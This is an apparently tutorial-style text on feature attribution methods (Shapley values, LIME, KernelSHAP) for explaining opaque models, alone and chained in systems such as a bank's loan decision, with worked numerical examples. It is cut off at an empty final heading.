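# Feature attribution for opaque models, alone and as parts of a larger system

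## Several models behind one decision, and what an attribution is

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the output of a trained model. A feature is one of the model's inputs, such as an applicant's income, and its attribution is a number that measures how much it contributed to one output. Researchers designed most of these methods for one model at a time. Many real decisions come from several models joined together, and defining "contributed" then takes more care.

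A bank's decision on a loan application can depend on several models. One company runs a fraud model on the applicant's records and sends the bank a score, and another company sends a score from a credit model. The bank puts both scores and its own data into a third model, which estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. If the estimate reaches a cutoff, say 0.5, the bank approves the loan. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) simulated these three models using home-equity credit data. Their fraud model uses features such as the age of the applicant's oldest account, and their credit model uses features such as the months since the last delinquency. The bank model uses the two scores and features such as the share of the credit limit that the applicant is already using.

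The *system* is all the models, rules and connections between them that turn the applicant's data into the final decision. Each learned model in the system is a *component*, and the number it passes on is its *component output*. A credit score is a component output. It is a prediction, whereas an attribution is part of an explanation of a prediction, but the two are easy to confuse because both are single numbers attached to an applicant.

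### How the models connect

The loan system's parts are connected in three ways. The fraud model and the credit model run in parallel, because both use the applicant's data and neither uses the other's score. The bank model runs in series with them, because its inputs include their outputs. The cutoff is a rule that people wrote and can change quickly, and it applies to the bank model's output.

*SMACE* (Lopardo, Garreau and colleagues, 2021) studies systems in which several models run in parallel and a set of rules uses their outputs to make a decision. Its example is a telephone company that offers a 10% discount to any customer aged 45 or under whose churn risk, a model's estimate that the customer will leave, is at least 0.5. It gives two reasons for a business to keep such rules outside the models. First, a company that becomes more cautious after a bad quarter can edit a rule in minutes,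 whereas it would have to retrain a model. Second, some requirements are strict, such as a minimum age of 21, and learned models are poorly suited to enforcing them.

Their method excludes models in series, which they call reasonable because the method still covers most real applications. Chen and colleagues, however, describe models in series as increasingly common, citing ensembles in which one model combines the predictions of others, neural networks that extract features for another model, and consumer scores like the one in the loan example. The exclusion does not suit lending, at least, because the credit score that a bank buys is often itself the output of a model.

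### Three questions about one refusal

In an invented example, one applicant has a recent missed payment and a short credit history, while another has no missed payment and a long history. All effects are assumed to add up. The first applicant's credit score is 600 and the other's is 700. The missed payment lowers her score by 80 points and the short history lowers it by 20. Each lost credit point lowers the bank model's output by 0.002. Her fraud score is also worse, entirely because of the short history, and that lowers the output by a further 0.05. The bank model's output is 0.45 for her and 0.70 for the other applicant, so with a cutoff of 0.5 the bank refuses her.

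People often run together three questions about a case like this. In the table, the bank model's output stands in for the decision.

| Question | Number to explain | Answer for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Which features moved a component's output? | Credit score: 600, not 700 | Missed payment −80, short history −20 |
| Which components moved the decision? | Bank model's output: 0.45, not 0.70 | Credit model −0.20, fraud model −0.05 |
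| Which original features moved the decision? | Bank model's output: 0.45, not 0.70 | Missed payment −0.16, short history −0.09 |

The short history accounts for a fifth of the fall in the credit score but more than a third of the fall in the bank model's output, because it also acts through the fraud model. An explanation of the credit score alone would not show this. An explanation of the bank model alone attributes its output only to the two scores. Chen and colleagues point out that consumers cannot see into those scores, and that the features behind them may be the ones that matter most. If a bank tells an applicant "your credit score was too low", she still does not know which facts about her affected the decision.

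Because the decision depends on a cutoff, the shares of the output in the table are not necessarily shares of the yes-or-no decision. The output would have been 0.54 with the missed payment alone and 0.61 with the short history alone. Either would have cleared the 0.5 cutoff, so it took both to produce the refusal.

### What kind of explanation this is

For some models, the bank could answer the first question by reading the parameters. In a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_n x_n$, each coefficient gives the effect of one feature. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that tree ensembles and deep networks perform too many operations for anyone to find a feature's role this way. Such a model is *opaque*. A simple model is also opaque to the bank if its owner keeps it secret.

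Most methods for opaque models are *post-hoc*, meaning that an analyst applies them after training, without changing the model. Many are also *model-agnostic*, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses to mean that they treat the model as a black box. The analyst chooses inputs, runs the model on them and records the outputs. This is easy with a model on one's own computer, but a bank that receives only a finished score from another company cannot do it.

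An explanation can be *global*, covering the model's behaviour as a whole, or *local*, covering a single output. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is a global attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature may matter a great deal across all applicants but hardly at all for a particular one, and vice versa. Attributions for a refused applicant are local, and the input whose output they explain is the *explained case* ("explicand" in some papers).

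A local attribution also needs something to compare the explained case with. This is the *baseline*, an input or set of inputs that the analyst picks; in the invented case it was the other applicant. For a linear model, the attribution to a feature is its coefficient $\beta_i$ times the difference between the explained case and the baseline on that feature. Using $\beta_i x_i$, the coefficient times the applicant's value, implicitly compares the applicant with someone whose value is zero, and an applicant aged zero is not a useful comparison.

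### The Shapley value

In most opaque models, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so there is no fixed coefficient to multiply a feature's value by. The obvious method, hiding one feature at a time and recording how far the output moves, can fail badly. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives the example of a model that computes "A or B", with both inputs equal to 1. If A is hidden, the output is still certain to be 1 because B is 1, and the same holds if B is hidden. The method therefore rates both features as irrelevant, though nothing else could have produced the result.

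Their remedy is to look at every subset of the features. This requires a *value function* $v(S)$, a rule that gives the model's output when only the features in the subset $S$ count as known. The simplest rule takes the features in $S$ from the explained case and the rest from a single baseline. (Two others, the marginal and the conditional, average over many possible fillings, the marginal regardless of the known features and the conditional given them.) The *Shapley value* of feature $i$, out of a set $N$ of $n$ features, is then

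$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly those features come before $i$. So the formula gives the average change in output from adding $i$, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time.

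Suppose $f = x_1 \cdot x_2$, the case to explain is (2, 3), and the baseline is (0, 1). The two features have four subsets, which requires four runs of the model.

| Known features | Input to the model | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1) | 0 |
| $x_1$ | (2, 1) | 2 |
| $x_2$ | (0, 3) | 0 |
| Both | (2, 3) | 6 |

If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 2, and $x_2$ then raises it from 2 to 6. If $x_2$ comes first, it changes nothing, and $x_1$ then raises the output from 0 to 6. The average contribution of $x_1$ is (2 + 6)/2 = 4, and the average contribution of $x_2$ is (4 + 0)/2 = 2.

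The feature with the smaller value gets the larger attribution because $x_1$ is 0 in the baseline, which makes the product 0 whatever the value of $x_2$. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions would be 3 and 3. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Even this two-feature product is an example, since its attributions depend on the choice of baseline. The same averaging also fixes the "A or B" case. If a hidden input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected output with nothing known is 3/4. Knowing that either input is 1 raises it to 1, and the formula divides the rise of 1/4 equally, giving each feature 1/8.

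Two properties of the Shapley value matter most for systems of several models. The first, *efficiency*, means that the attributions sum to the output minus the baseline output. In the product, 4 + 2 = 6 − 0. Sarpong and Commey call this property completeness. Efficiency makes attributions easy to check and gives them the units of the output, but it does not determine them uniquely, since 6 and 0 would also sum to 6.

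*Linearity* means that the attributions of a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their attributions, as long as the explained case and the baseline stay fixed. Suppose a second model computes $x_1 + x_2$, which gives attributions of 2 and 2. A system that averages the two models then has attributions of 3 and 2, halfway between (4, 2) and (2, 2). Running the four subsets through the averaged function gives the same numbers. Linearity applies only to weighted sums, so it does not extend to a cutoff.

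Štrumbelj and Kononenko present the theorem that makes the Shapley value attractive. For a given value function, exactly one set of attributions satisfies efficiency, additivity (linearity restricted to plain sums) and two fairness requirements: features with identical effects get equal attributions, and a feature with no effect gets zero. The theorem does not specify which value function to use.

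### Where the methods came from

The formula is much older than the models it is now used to explain. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to evaluate a player's prospects in a game with many players, according to *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008). Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Štrumbelj and Kononenko replaced players with feature values and, because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature, estimated the average from a random sample of orders. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues took a different approach with LIME, which fits a simple model to the opaque one in the neighbourhood of the explained case. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) combined the two approaches under the name SHAP. It showed that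 LIME, Shapley sampling and four other methods all explain an output as a sum of feature effects, and that within this class only Shapley values satisfy three properties Lundberg and Lee considered desirable, one of them close to efficiency. Methods then multiplied quickly, and a 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues compares 24 algorithms for Shapley attributions alone.

### A model's behaviour, not a cause in the world

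In the loan example, the −0.16 for the missed payment means that the bank model's output would have been 0.16 higher if the credit model had received a clean payment record and every other input had stayed the same. It does not show whether missing a payment makes this applicant less likely to repay, or what would happen if she settled the debt tomorrow, since that might change her balance and other features too. The survey by Chen and colleagues makes this point about the marginal value function, which intervenes on the values that enter the model, not on the real-world quantities behind them. Sarpong and Commey add that attributions become causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose that studies rarely state and that hold even less often.

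The model may also have learned something false. Štrumbelj and Kononenko let a neural network overfit a data set in which every feature was irrelevant to the answer. Its accuracy was 0.5, no better than always guessing the more common class. They argue that a method should describe what the network learned, correct or not, because that is the purpose of an explanation. On that view, an attribution that seems absurd to a loan officer may accurately describe a bad model, and she cannot tell from the attribution alone whether the method or the model is at fault.

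## Specifying the question before computing anything

Two analysts can explain the same loan refusal, get different attributions and both be right, because they asked different questions. Four choices define the question: which output to explain, what counts as a feature, which baseline to compare with, and what it means for a feature to be unknown. When a bank's system uses models from several companies, each company may make these choices without consulting the others, and the bank then has no sound way to combine their attributions.

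### The output

The bank model could express its estimate as a probability of repayment or as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of repayment to the probability of default. Chen and colleagues can explain either with their method, and they remark that non-technical readers often find probabilities easier. Both scales rank applicants in the same order, but rescaling the attributions on one doesn't give the attributions on the other, because the same change in log-odds changes the probability a lot near 0.5 and hardly at all near 0 or 1.

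An analyst can also explain the decision itself, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. In the invented example, the refused applicant fell below the cutoff only with both the missed payment and the short history. Whichever feature is added second therefore accounts for the whole drop from 1 to 0, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature −½. The two features mattered equally to the decision, even though the missed payment mattered more to the estimate.

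An analyst can also attribute the model's loss, which measures how wrong a prediction was. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality on US health surveys from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on surveys from 2009 to 2014. In the last four years of test data, they changed weight from kilograms to pounds to imitate a recording error. Attributions for the model's output looked roughly the same as in the training data, so an analyst could easily have missed the error. The model predicted lower mortality at higher weights, so the inflated values made it misclassify many people who had died, and attributions for the loss exposed the error in that group. Among survivors the error stayed hidden, because the inflated values only made the model's correct predictions more confident.

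Attributing the loss is a good way to find faults in a model, but it can't explain a decision in a loan refusal letter, because the loss depends on whether the applicant would have repaid, and nobody knows that yet.

### The features and their grouping

Suppose a model computes $x_1 x_2 x_3$, and every feature equals 1 in the explained case and 0 in the baseline. The output stays at 0 until all three features change to 1, so each gets an attribution of ⅓. Now suppose $x_2$ and $x_3$ are two measures of credit history. Credit history gets ⅔ if the analyst adds up their attributions, but ½ if the analyst treats them as one feature from the start, because only two features then share the output.

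Both procedures are legitimate, but their results are not interchangeable. Chen and colleagues use the first to explain models of gene expression. They sum the attributions of the genes in each biological pathway, then rescale because some genes belong to several pathways. For a system of models, it is safest to agree on the most detailed list of features that any company will report, because the bank can add up the figures for five credit-history columns later but cannot recover them from a single "credit history" figure.

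### The baseline

For the product $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), moving the baseline from (0, 1) to (0, 0) changes the attributions from 4 and 2 to 3 and 3. With the baseline at (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves the product at 0, so the features split the output of 6 equally. The baseline output is 0 in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from the outputs alone which baseline the analyst used.

Analysts often use a whole population as the baseline. Chen and colleagues show that, under the marginal value function, attributions against a population are the average of the attributions against each of its members. Comparing the explained case with the average member is a shortcut, but it gives a different answer for most nonlinear models. For example, if the population is (0, 0) and (2, 2), the attributions of the product are 3 and 3 against the first member and 0 and 2 against the second, which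 average to 1.5 and 2.5. Against the average member, (1, 1), they are 2 and 3.

A feature that has the same value in the explained case and in every baseline gets an attribution of zero, however heavily the model relies on it. In image classification, Chen and colleagues found that black pixels received almost no attribution against an all-black baseline, even where they were visibly part of the object. They received a large share when the baseline was 1,000 random training images.

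The same researchers explained a neural network that predicts whether a person will die within 15 years. When they compared a 74-year-old man with the general population, age and sex had large attributions because that population includes many women and younger people. When they compared him only with other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more. Both comparisons explain the same prediction, but the first addresses why his risk differs from most people's and the second why it differs from that of other older men.

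They tested the second set of attributions on men aged 62 to 75, replacing features with the group's mean values in order of attribution and recording how the output changed. Attributions computed against older men identified the influential features much better than attributions computed against everyone. Because the replacement values also came from older men, the test confirms that these attributions answer the question about older men, but an analyst cannot use it to decide which question to ask.

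Chen and colleagues recommend grouping people by characteristics they cannot change, such as age and sex, and drawing each person's baseline from their own group. This is sensible for a doctor looking for risks a patient can reduce, but in lending it could hide discrimination. If a bank compares women only with women, sex will have an attribution of zero even if the model penalises every woman who applies.

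### What it means for a feature to be unknown

When only the features in $S$ are known, the marginal and conditional value functions fill in the rest differently:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the unknown features. The marginal version draws the unknown features from the whole baseline population, while the conditional version draws them only from people who share the known values. If the features are independent, the two versions give the same result.

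Suppose a model computes $f = x_1$ and never uses $x_2$, which is an exact copy of $x_1$ in the data. Both features have a mean of 0, and the case to be explained is (1, 1).

| Known features | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two value functions differ only in the third row. Under the conditional one, if $x_2$ is known to be 1, then $x_1$ must be 1 too, so the expected output rises to 1. The marginal attributions for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and 0, and the conditional attributions are ½ and ½.

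### Fidelity to the model or to the data

The title of *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) fairly summarizes the dispute over which version to use. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make the causal case for the marginal value function. They distinguish a feature of the real object, such as an applicant's actual income, from the number entered in the model's income field. The model's output depends only on the numbers in the fields, so an analyst can set one field, let the others vary as they normally do, and observe the effect without a theory of how income and employment influence each other. The marginal value function computes this effect. The conditional one adds whatever the known features reveal about the unknown ones, so it can credit a feature that the model ignores, as in the table.

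The Shapley value guarantees that a feature with no effect gets zero, but Janzing and colleagues explain that this guarantee applies to effects on the value function, not on the model. Learning $x_2$ changes the conditional value function from 0 to 1, so the formula correctly gives $x_2$ a share even though the model ignores it.

They also compared the two versions on linear models, where they took the correct attribution to be the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Marginal attributions came closer on both simulated data and smartphone motion data. The experiment adds little to the argument, because for a linear model the marginal Shapley value equals that formula by definition, apart from sampling error.

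On the opposing side, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that assuming independence can produce very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model. The two groups disagree about how to measure accuracy rather than about a calculation. Aas and colleagues measure it against the conditional Shapley value and Janzing and colleagues measure it against the coefficients, so each group's standard favours its own method.

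The best argument against the marginal version is that it can create impossible inputs. Filling in features regardless of the known ones can produce a 22-year-old applicant whose oldest account is 30 years old. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the case of a model whose third feature is always the product of the first two. Filling in the third from other people's records will almost certainly produce a combination that cannot exist. The attribution then depends partly on the model's output for an input unlike anything in its training data. The paper also cites an attack that exploits this, in which a model discriminates when scoring real applicants but not artificial ones.

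Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, used synthetic data to measure how often marginal explanations go wrong. Each normal point had 20 features that all gave noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five features read the opposite value. A model detected the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give those five features the five largest attributions. Marginal explanations failed this test a quarter of the time with minimal noise and two-thirds of the time at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations failed far less often. The model's outputs showed that mixing features from different points had created new outliers, so the marginal method was comparing one anomaly with others. Few real data sets have features so tightly linked, so the error rates will not carry over to ordinary loan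 data, though the same problem could occur there.

A second experiment by Frye and colleagues is more open to interpretation. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two models made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the data, the new model's marginal attribution for sex was zero, but the two models' conditional attributions were similar. Frye and colleagues regard the zero as a failure because the second model treats people almost exactly as the first did.

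A defender of the marginal version can accept the result but reject the conclusion, because changing the sex field no longer changes the second model's output and the zero attribution correctly reflects that. Kumar and colleagues report that Merrick and Taly, who favour the marginal version, find it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect when changed. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses sex directly should want the zero, but one looking for proxies should not. In redlining, for example, a lender uses neighbourhood as a proxy for race.

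The conditional version also has problems. It requires $2^d$ conditional distributions for $d$ features, and because these are unknown, the analyst has to estimate them with another model. Frye and colleagues propose either training a generative model to fill in the missing features realistically or training a model to predict the value function directly. Sarpong and Commey object that the generative model then needs validating too, and that nobody has settled how to validate it.

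Kumar and colleagues also prove that adding a redundant column changes conditional attributions. Suppose the model computes $A \cdot B$, the two features are independent with mean 0, and both equal 1. Each gets an attribution of ½. If we add a third feature, $C$, that is an exact copy of $B$, the attribution of $A$ rises to ⅔, while $B$ and $C$ get ⅙ each. $A$ now looks four times as important as $B$, although the predictions haven't changed. Marginal attributions would stay at ½ for $A$ and $B$, with 0 for $C$. One proposed fix is to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects, which gives 0 to a feature known to be a copy. Kumar and colleagues reply that the explanation then depends heavily on how much the analyst already knows about those causes.

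They call the choice between the two versions a catch-22, and some of their objections apply to both. If a model multiplies independent features that each have a mean of 0, every feature gets the same attribution, even if one value is far larger than the rest. People also can't tell from an attribution what to do. Take a model with one input, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, compared with an average of 0, so $x$ gets an attribution of +2. She might conclude that she should raise $x$ further, but $x = 1$ already gives the highest possible output.

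*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for functions of yes-or-no inputs, an irrelevant feature can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. It counts a feature as relevant if the feature belongs to some minimal set of facts that guarantees the output. Shapley values can therefore mislead a reader who takes them to identify such facts. Someone who wants to know which facts were enough to guarantee a refusal should look for those facts directly.

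No single value function is correct for every purpose. The conditional version suits questions about the data. Frye and colleagues prove that, for a perfectly accurate model, it measures how well each feature predicts the outcome. When they retrained a model on every subset of ten features in a survey of drug use, the average gains in accuracy agreed with the conditional attributions. The marginal version suits questions about what a particular model does with its inputs, which is usually what an applicant or a bank wants to know about a refusal. Sarpong and Commey describe the debate as ongoing, but recommend the marginal version as the default for tree models on tabular data, with a discussion of the conditional version when features are structurally linked.

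Systems of several models give another practical reason to start with marginal attributions. Conditional attributions for the loan decision would require the joint distribution of all the original features, and no company in the example has all of those features. Marginal attributions require only a set of baseline applicants for whom each company has its own columns. Choosing baseline applicants broadly similar to the one being assessed may also reduce the number of unrealistic inputs, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

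### A specification for every owner

Naming a software package does not settle these choices. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function but approximated it by assuming that features are independent, so their general-purpose algorithm computes the marginal one. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with the marginal one. The tree version of SHAP offers two settings, and Sarpong and Commey note that these give different attributions whenever features are correlated.

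Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, covering the question, the method and the evidence. Their one-paragraph example, for a credit-risk model, lists the output (probability of default), the 14 features, the baseline (1,000 training records) and the value function (marginal), and includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. They assume a single model, so the version below adapts the checklist to the loan system and adds an item for component outputs. It omits the items on testing, which the owners can complete only after computing attributions.

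| Item | Entry for the loan system |
|---|---|
| Explained case | One applicant's records, all from the same date |
| Final output | Bank model's probability of repayment, before the cutoff |
| Component outputs | Credit and fraud scores, on the scales the bank model receives |
| Features | One list of named columns for all three companies, with any groups defined on that list |
| Baseline | The same 1,000 past applicants at every company, matched by identifier |
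| Value function | Marginal, filling in all unknown features from one baseline applicant at a time |
| Computation | Software, version, settings, number of samples and random seed |
| Known weaknesses | Strongly correlated features, including pairs held by different companies |

The baseline entry must specify the same people for both companies, not just similar people. If the credit company and the fraud company each fill in missing values from their own customers, their attributions start from different populations and can't together explain the bank's decision relative to a single baseline.

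A mismatch in value functions is harder to notice. In the earlier example, the feature $x_1$ has an unused copy $x_2$, both have a mean of 0, and the case being explained is (1, 1). If the credit component computes $2x_1$, the fraud component computes $x_1$, and the bank subtracts the fraud score from the credit score, the final output is $x_1$, which equals 1. By linearity, the bank can subtract the fraud attributions from the credit attributions, provided both companies used the same value function.

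| Value functions | Credit attributions ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Fraud attributions ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Credit minus fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both marginal | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Both conditional | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Credit conditional, fraud marginal | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

In the last row, the feature that drives both components gets no attribution, and the feature that neither component uses gets all of it. Neither value function gives that result when applied consistently. The attributions still sum to 1, the correct total, so an efficiency check would not catch the error. The bank would find it only by asking both companies which value function they had used.

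## Computing attributions for one component

Once the specification is agreed, the credit company in the loan example has to compute an attribution for each of its model's features. Several procedures only require running the model. They can all be done by hand for the product $f = x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), with baseline (0, 1). Its output is 0 with neither feature known, 2 with only $x_1$ known, 0 with only $x_2$ known, and 6 with both known.

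### Leave-one-out replacement

The simplest procedure is to start from the case being explained, reset one feature to its baseline value and record how far the output falls. Resetting $x_1$ changes the input to (0, 3) and the output from 6 to 0, so $x_1$ gets an attribution of 6. Resetting $x_2$ instead changes the input to (2, 1) and the output from 6 to 2, so $x_2$ gets 4.

For $d$ features and one baseline, this takes $d + 1$ runs. It involves no random draws, so a second analyst will get the same numbers. Each number is also easy to interpret, as the drop in output if that feature alone had its baseline value. But the two numbers add up to 10, and the output is only 6 above the baseline output.

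### LIME

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model to the opaque one near the case being explained. It generates thousands of altered copies of the case and uses a string of ones and zeros to record which parts of the original each copy keeps. In a text classifier, a zero means that the copy lacks a certain word. The opaque model scores every copy, and LIME gives each copy a weight of $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls. LIME then picks $K$ features with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero, fits a weighted linear model to those features, and returns only their coefficients.

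The method runs the model once on each copy. Ribeiro and colleagues report that using 5,000 copies to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

The product has only four on/off combinations, so a simplified LIME can use each once. Suppose a combination's weight halves for every feature that is off, giving 1 for both on, ½ for each single feature, and ¼ for both off. With weights of this form, each coefficient is the weighted average output with the feature on minus the weighted average with it off. With $x_1$ on, the outputs are 6 (weight 1) and 2 (weight ½), which average 4.67. With $x_1$ off, both outputs are 0, so its coefficient is 4.67. For $x_2$, the averages are 4 and 1.33, so its coefficient is 2.67. The intercept is −1.78, so the fitted line predicts 5.56 at the explained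 case, where the true output is 6, and −1.78 at the baseline, where the true output is 0. The coefficients always add up to the fitted line's rise between these two points, which here is 7.33, while the model's output rises by 6.

The software that people use on tables of data works differently. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out its default behaviour for continuous features:

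1. It divides each feature's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data.
2. To make a sample, it picks one bin at random for every feature, then draws a value inside that bin from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges.
3. It marks a feature as "on" if the sampled value lies in the same bin as the explained case.
4. It weights the sample by $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, where $k$ is the number of features that are off and $\nu = \sqrt{0.75d}$.
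5. It fits a linear model to 5,000 such samples, with a penalty too small to matter at that sample size.

Here "off" means any of the other three bins, so there is no baseline applicant, and the credit company can't make the default version use the baseline in the specification. The explanation is also less local than the name suggests. A sample that differs from the applicant on every feature still counts about half as much as one that matches on all of them, because $k = d$ gives a weight of $\exp(-2/3)$, or about 0.51, for any number of features.

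With binning, two applicants who fall into the same bins also get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, while a small change in income that crosses a bin boundary can produce a completely different one. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, as the number of samples grows, the coefficients settle at fixed values, which are zero for features the model never uses. They also prove that the coefficients for a sum of two models are the sum of their separate coefficients, so LIME has linearity even though it lacks efficiency. But on models that divide the inputs into regions, such as decision trees, they found artefacts that could mislead a reader.

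### Sampling orders

Computing a Shapley value exactly requires the value function $v(S)$ for all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features, or about a million subsets for 20 features. Sarpong and Commey consider exact computation generally infeasible beyond 20 features. The oldest remedy is to sample random feature orders. For each order, the analyst starts at the baseline, switches the features one at a time to their values in the explained case, and credits each feature with the resulting change in output. A feature's average credit over many orders estimates its Shapley value.

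For the product, one order attributes 2 to $x_1$ and 4 to $x_2$, and the other attributes 6 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of 4 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. The attributions in each order sum to 6, the total change from the baseline output to the final one, because each change starts from the output that the previous change produced.

All orders share the same first and last subsets, so $M$ orders need at most $M(d-1) + 2$ evaluations of $v$. Each evaluation takes one run of the model with a single baseline, but with 1,000 baseline applicants the analyst has to run the model 1,000 times and average the results. Drawing one baseline applicant at random for each order takes fewer runs, and the estimate is still right on average, but it varies more.

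The variance of the estimate is proportional to $1/M$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. In the product, the contribution of $x_1$ is 2 or 6 with equal probability, which gives a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is therefore 0.2 after 100 orders and 0.1 after 400. Checking the total does not reveal this error. A single order can give 2 and 4, which sum correctly to 6 even though both are wrong.

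### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee found that a LIME-style regression gives exact Shapley values if the weights are right. Their method, KernelSHAP, works on the same on/off combinations and gives a subset $S$ the weight

$$w(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

In a model with ten features, a subset of one or nine features gets a weight of 0.1, and a subset of five gets about 0.0014. LIME's weights keep falling with distance from the explained case, but these rise again to the same height near the baseline. For the empty and full subsets, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite. In practice, the fitted model must match the true output exactly for both subsets, which implies efficiency.

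For the product, the line has to pass through 0 at the baseline and 6 at the explained case, so $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 6$. The other two subsets have equal weights of ½, and the regression minimises

$$\tfrac12(\phi_1 - 2)^2 + \tfrac12(\phi_2 - 0)^2$$

The two single-feature outputs add up to 2, which is 4 short of the required total. The best fit splits this shortfall equally between the features, which again gives attributions of 4 and 2.

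With more features, KernelSHAP samples subsets with probability proportional to their weights and fits an ordinary regression to them under the same two constraints, which gives an attribution for every feature. Lundberg and Lee report that it reaches a given accuracy with fewer model runs than order sampling, because each run contributes to the estimates of all the features.

### Why only the Shapley methods sum to 6

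Changing $x_1$ alone raises the product's output by 2, and changing $x_2$ alone leaves it unchanged. The remaining 4 appears only when both features change. This is their *interaction*, and the methods differ in how much of it they assign to each feature.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum | Interaction given to each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 4 | 10 | All of it |
| Simplified LIME | 4.67 | 2.67 | 7.33 | Two-thirds |
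| Order sampling, both orders | 4 | 2 | 6 | Half |
| KernelSHAP, all subsets | 4 | 2 | 6 | Half |

Resetting either feature removes the whole interaction, so leave-one-out counts it twice. This double counting also causes its failure on "A or B". Against a baseline of (0, 0), each input alone raises the output by 1, the interaction is −1, and leave-one-out includes the full −1 in each input's attribution.

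LIME gets two-thirds because it puts two-thirds of the total weight on combinations in which the other feature is on. Equal weights would give a half, and so attributions of 4 and 2, but that agreement holds only for two features. For $x_1 x_2 x_3$, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of zeros, a regression with equal weights gives each feature ¼, for a total of ¾, although the output rises by 1.

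### Measuring the sampling error

Running a sampling-based method again with a different seed shows whether its results are stable. *S-LIME* (2021) did this with LIME on a random forest trained on breast cancer data, explaining the same prediction repeatedly with 1,000 samples each time. The top five features changed from run to run. More samples would help, but it is hard to know how many are needed without repeating the experiment. *GLIME* (2023) traces the instability mainly to the interaction between LIME's weights and its penalty on the coefficients. If most samples get weights close to zero, the data have little effect on the fit and the penalty dominates. Garreau and von Luxburg see the same effect in tabular LIME when the bandwidth $\nu$ is small, but not at its default value, which is large.

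*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) separates the error in KernelSHAP's estimates into variance (scatter between runs) and bias (a consistent miss in one direction). Covert and Lee explained one census-income prediction 250 times and compared the results with accurate Shapley values. Almost all of the error was variance, which is useful because an analyst can observe variance but can't observe bias without the right answer. They also derived a version of KernelSHAP that provably has no bias, but its variance was so much larger that they recommend the original.

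Repeating the whole computation takes a lot of compute, but the analyst can estimate the variance from the samples of a single run. The variance shrinks roughly as $1/n$ with the number of sampled subsets, so the analyst can attach a confidence interval to each attribution and forecast how many more samples a narrower interval would need. *SHAP@k* (2023) uses such intervals for the smaller task of identifying the $k$ most important features. If a refusal letter lists only four reasons, the company can stop sampling once the top four features are clear.

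Researchers who develop estimators need the correct attributions to measure an estimator's error. For a model with few features, even a neural network, they can compute them by evaluating every subset of features. With more features, they can use tree models, for which an exact algorithm exists, or a reference estimate made with far more evaluations than the estimator being tested. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) used 200,000 evaluations for its reference estimate on a problem with 50 sources of training data in place of features.

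### Reducing it by sampling in pairs

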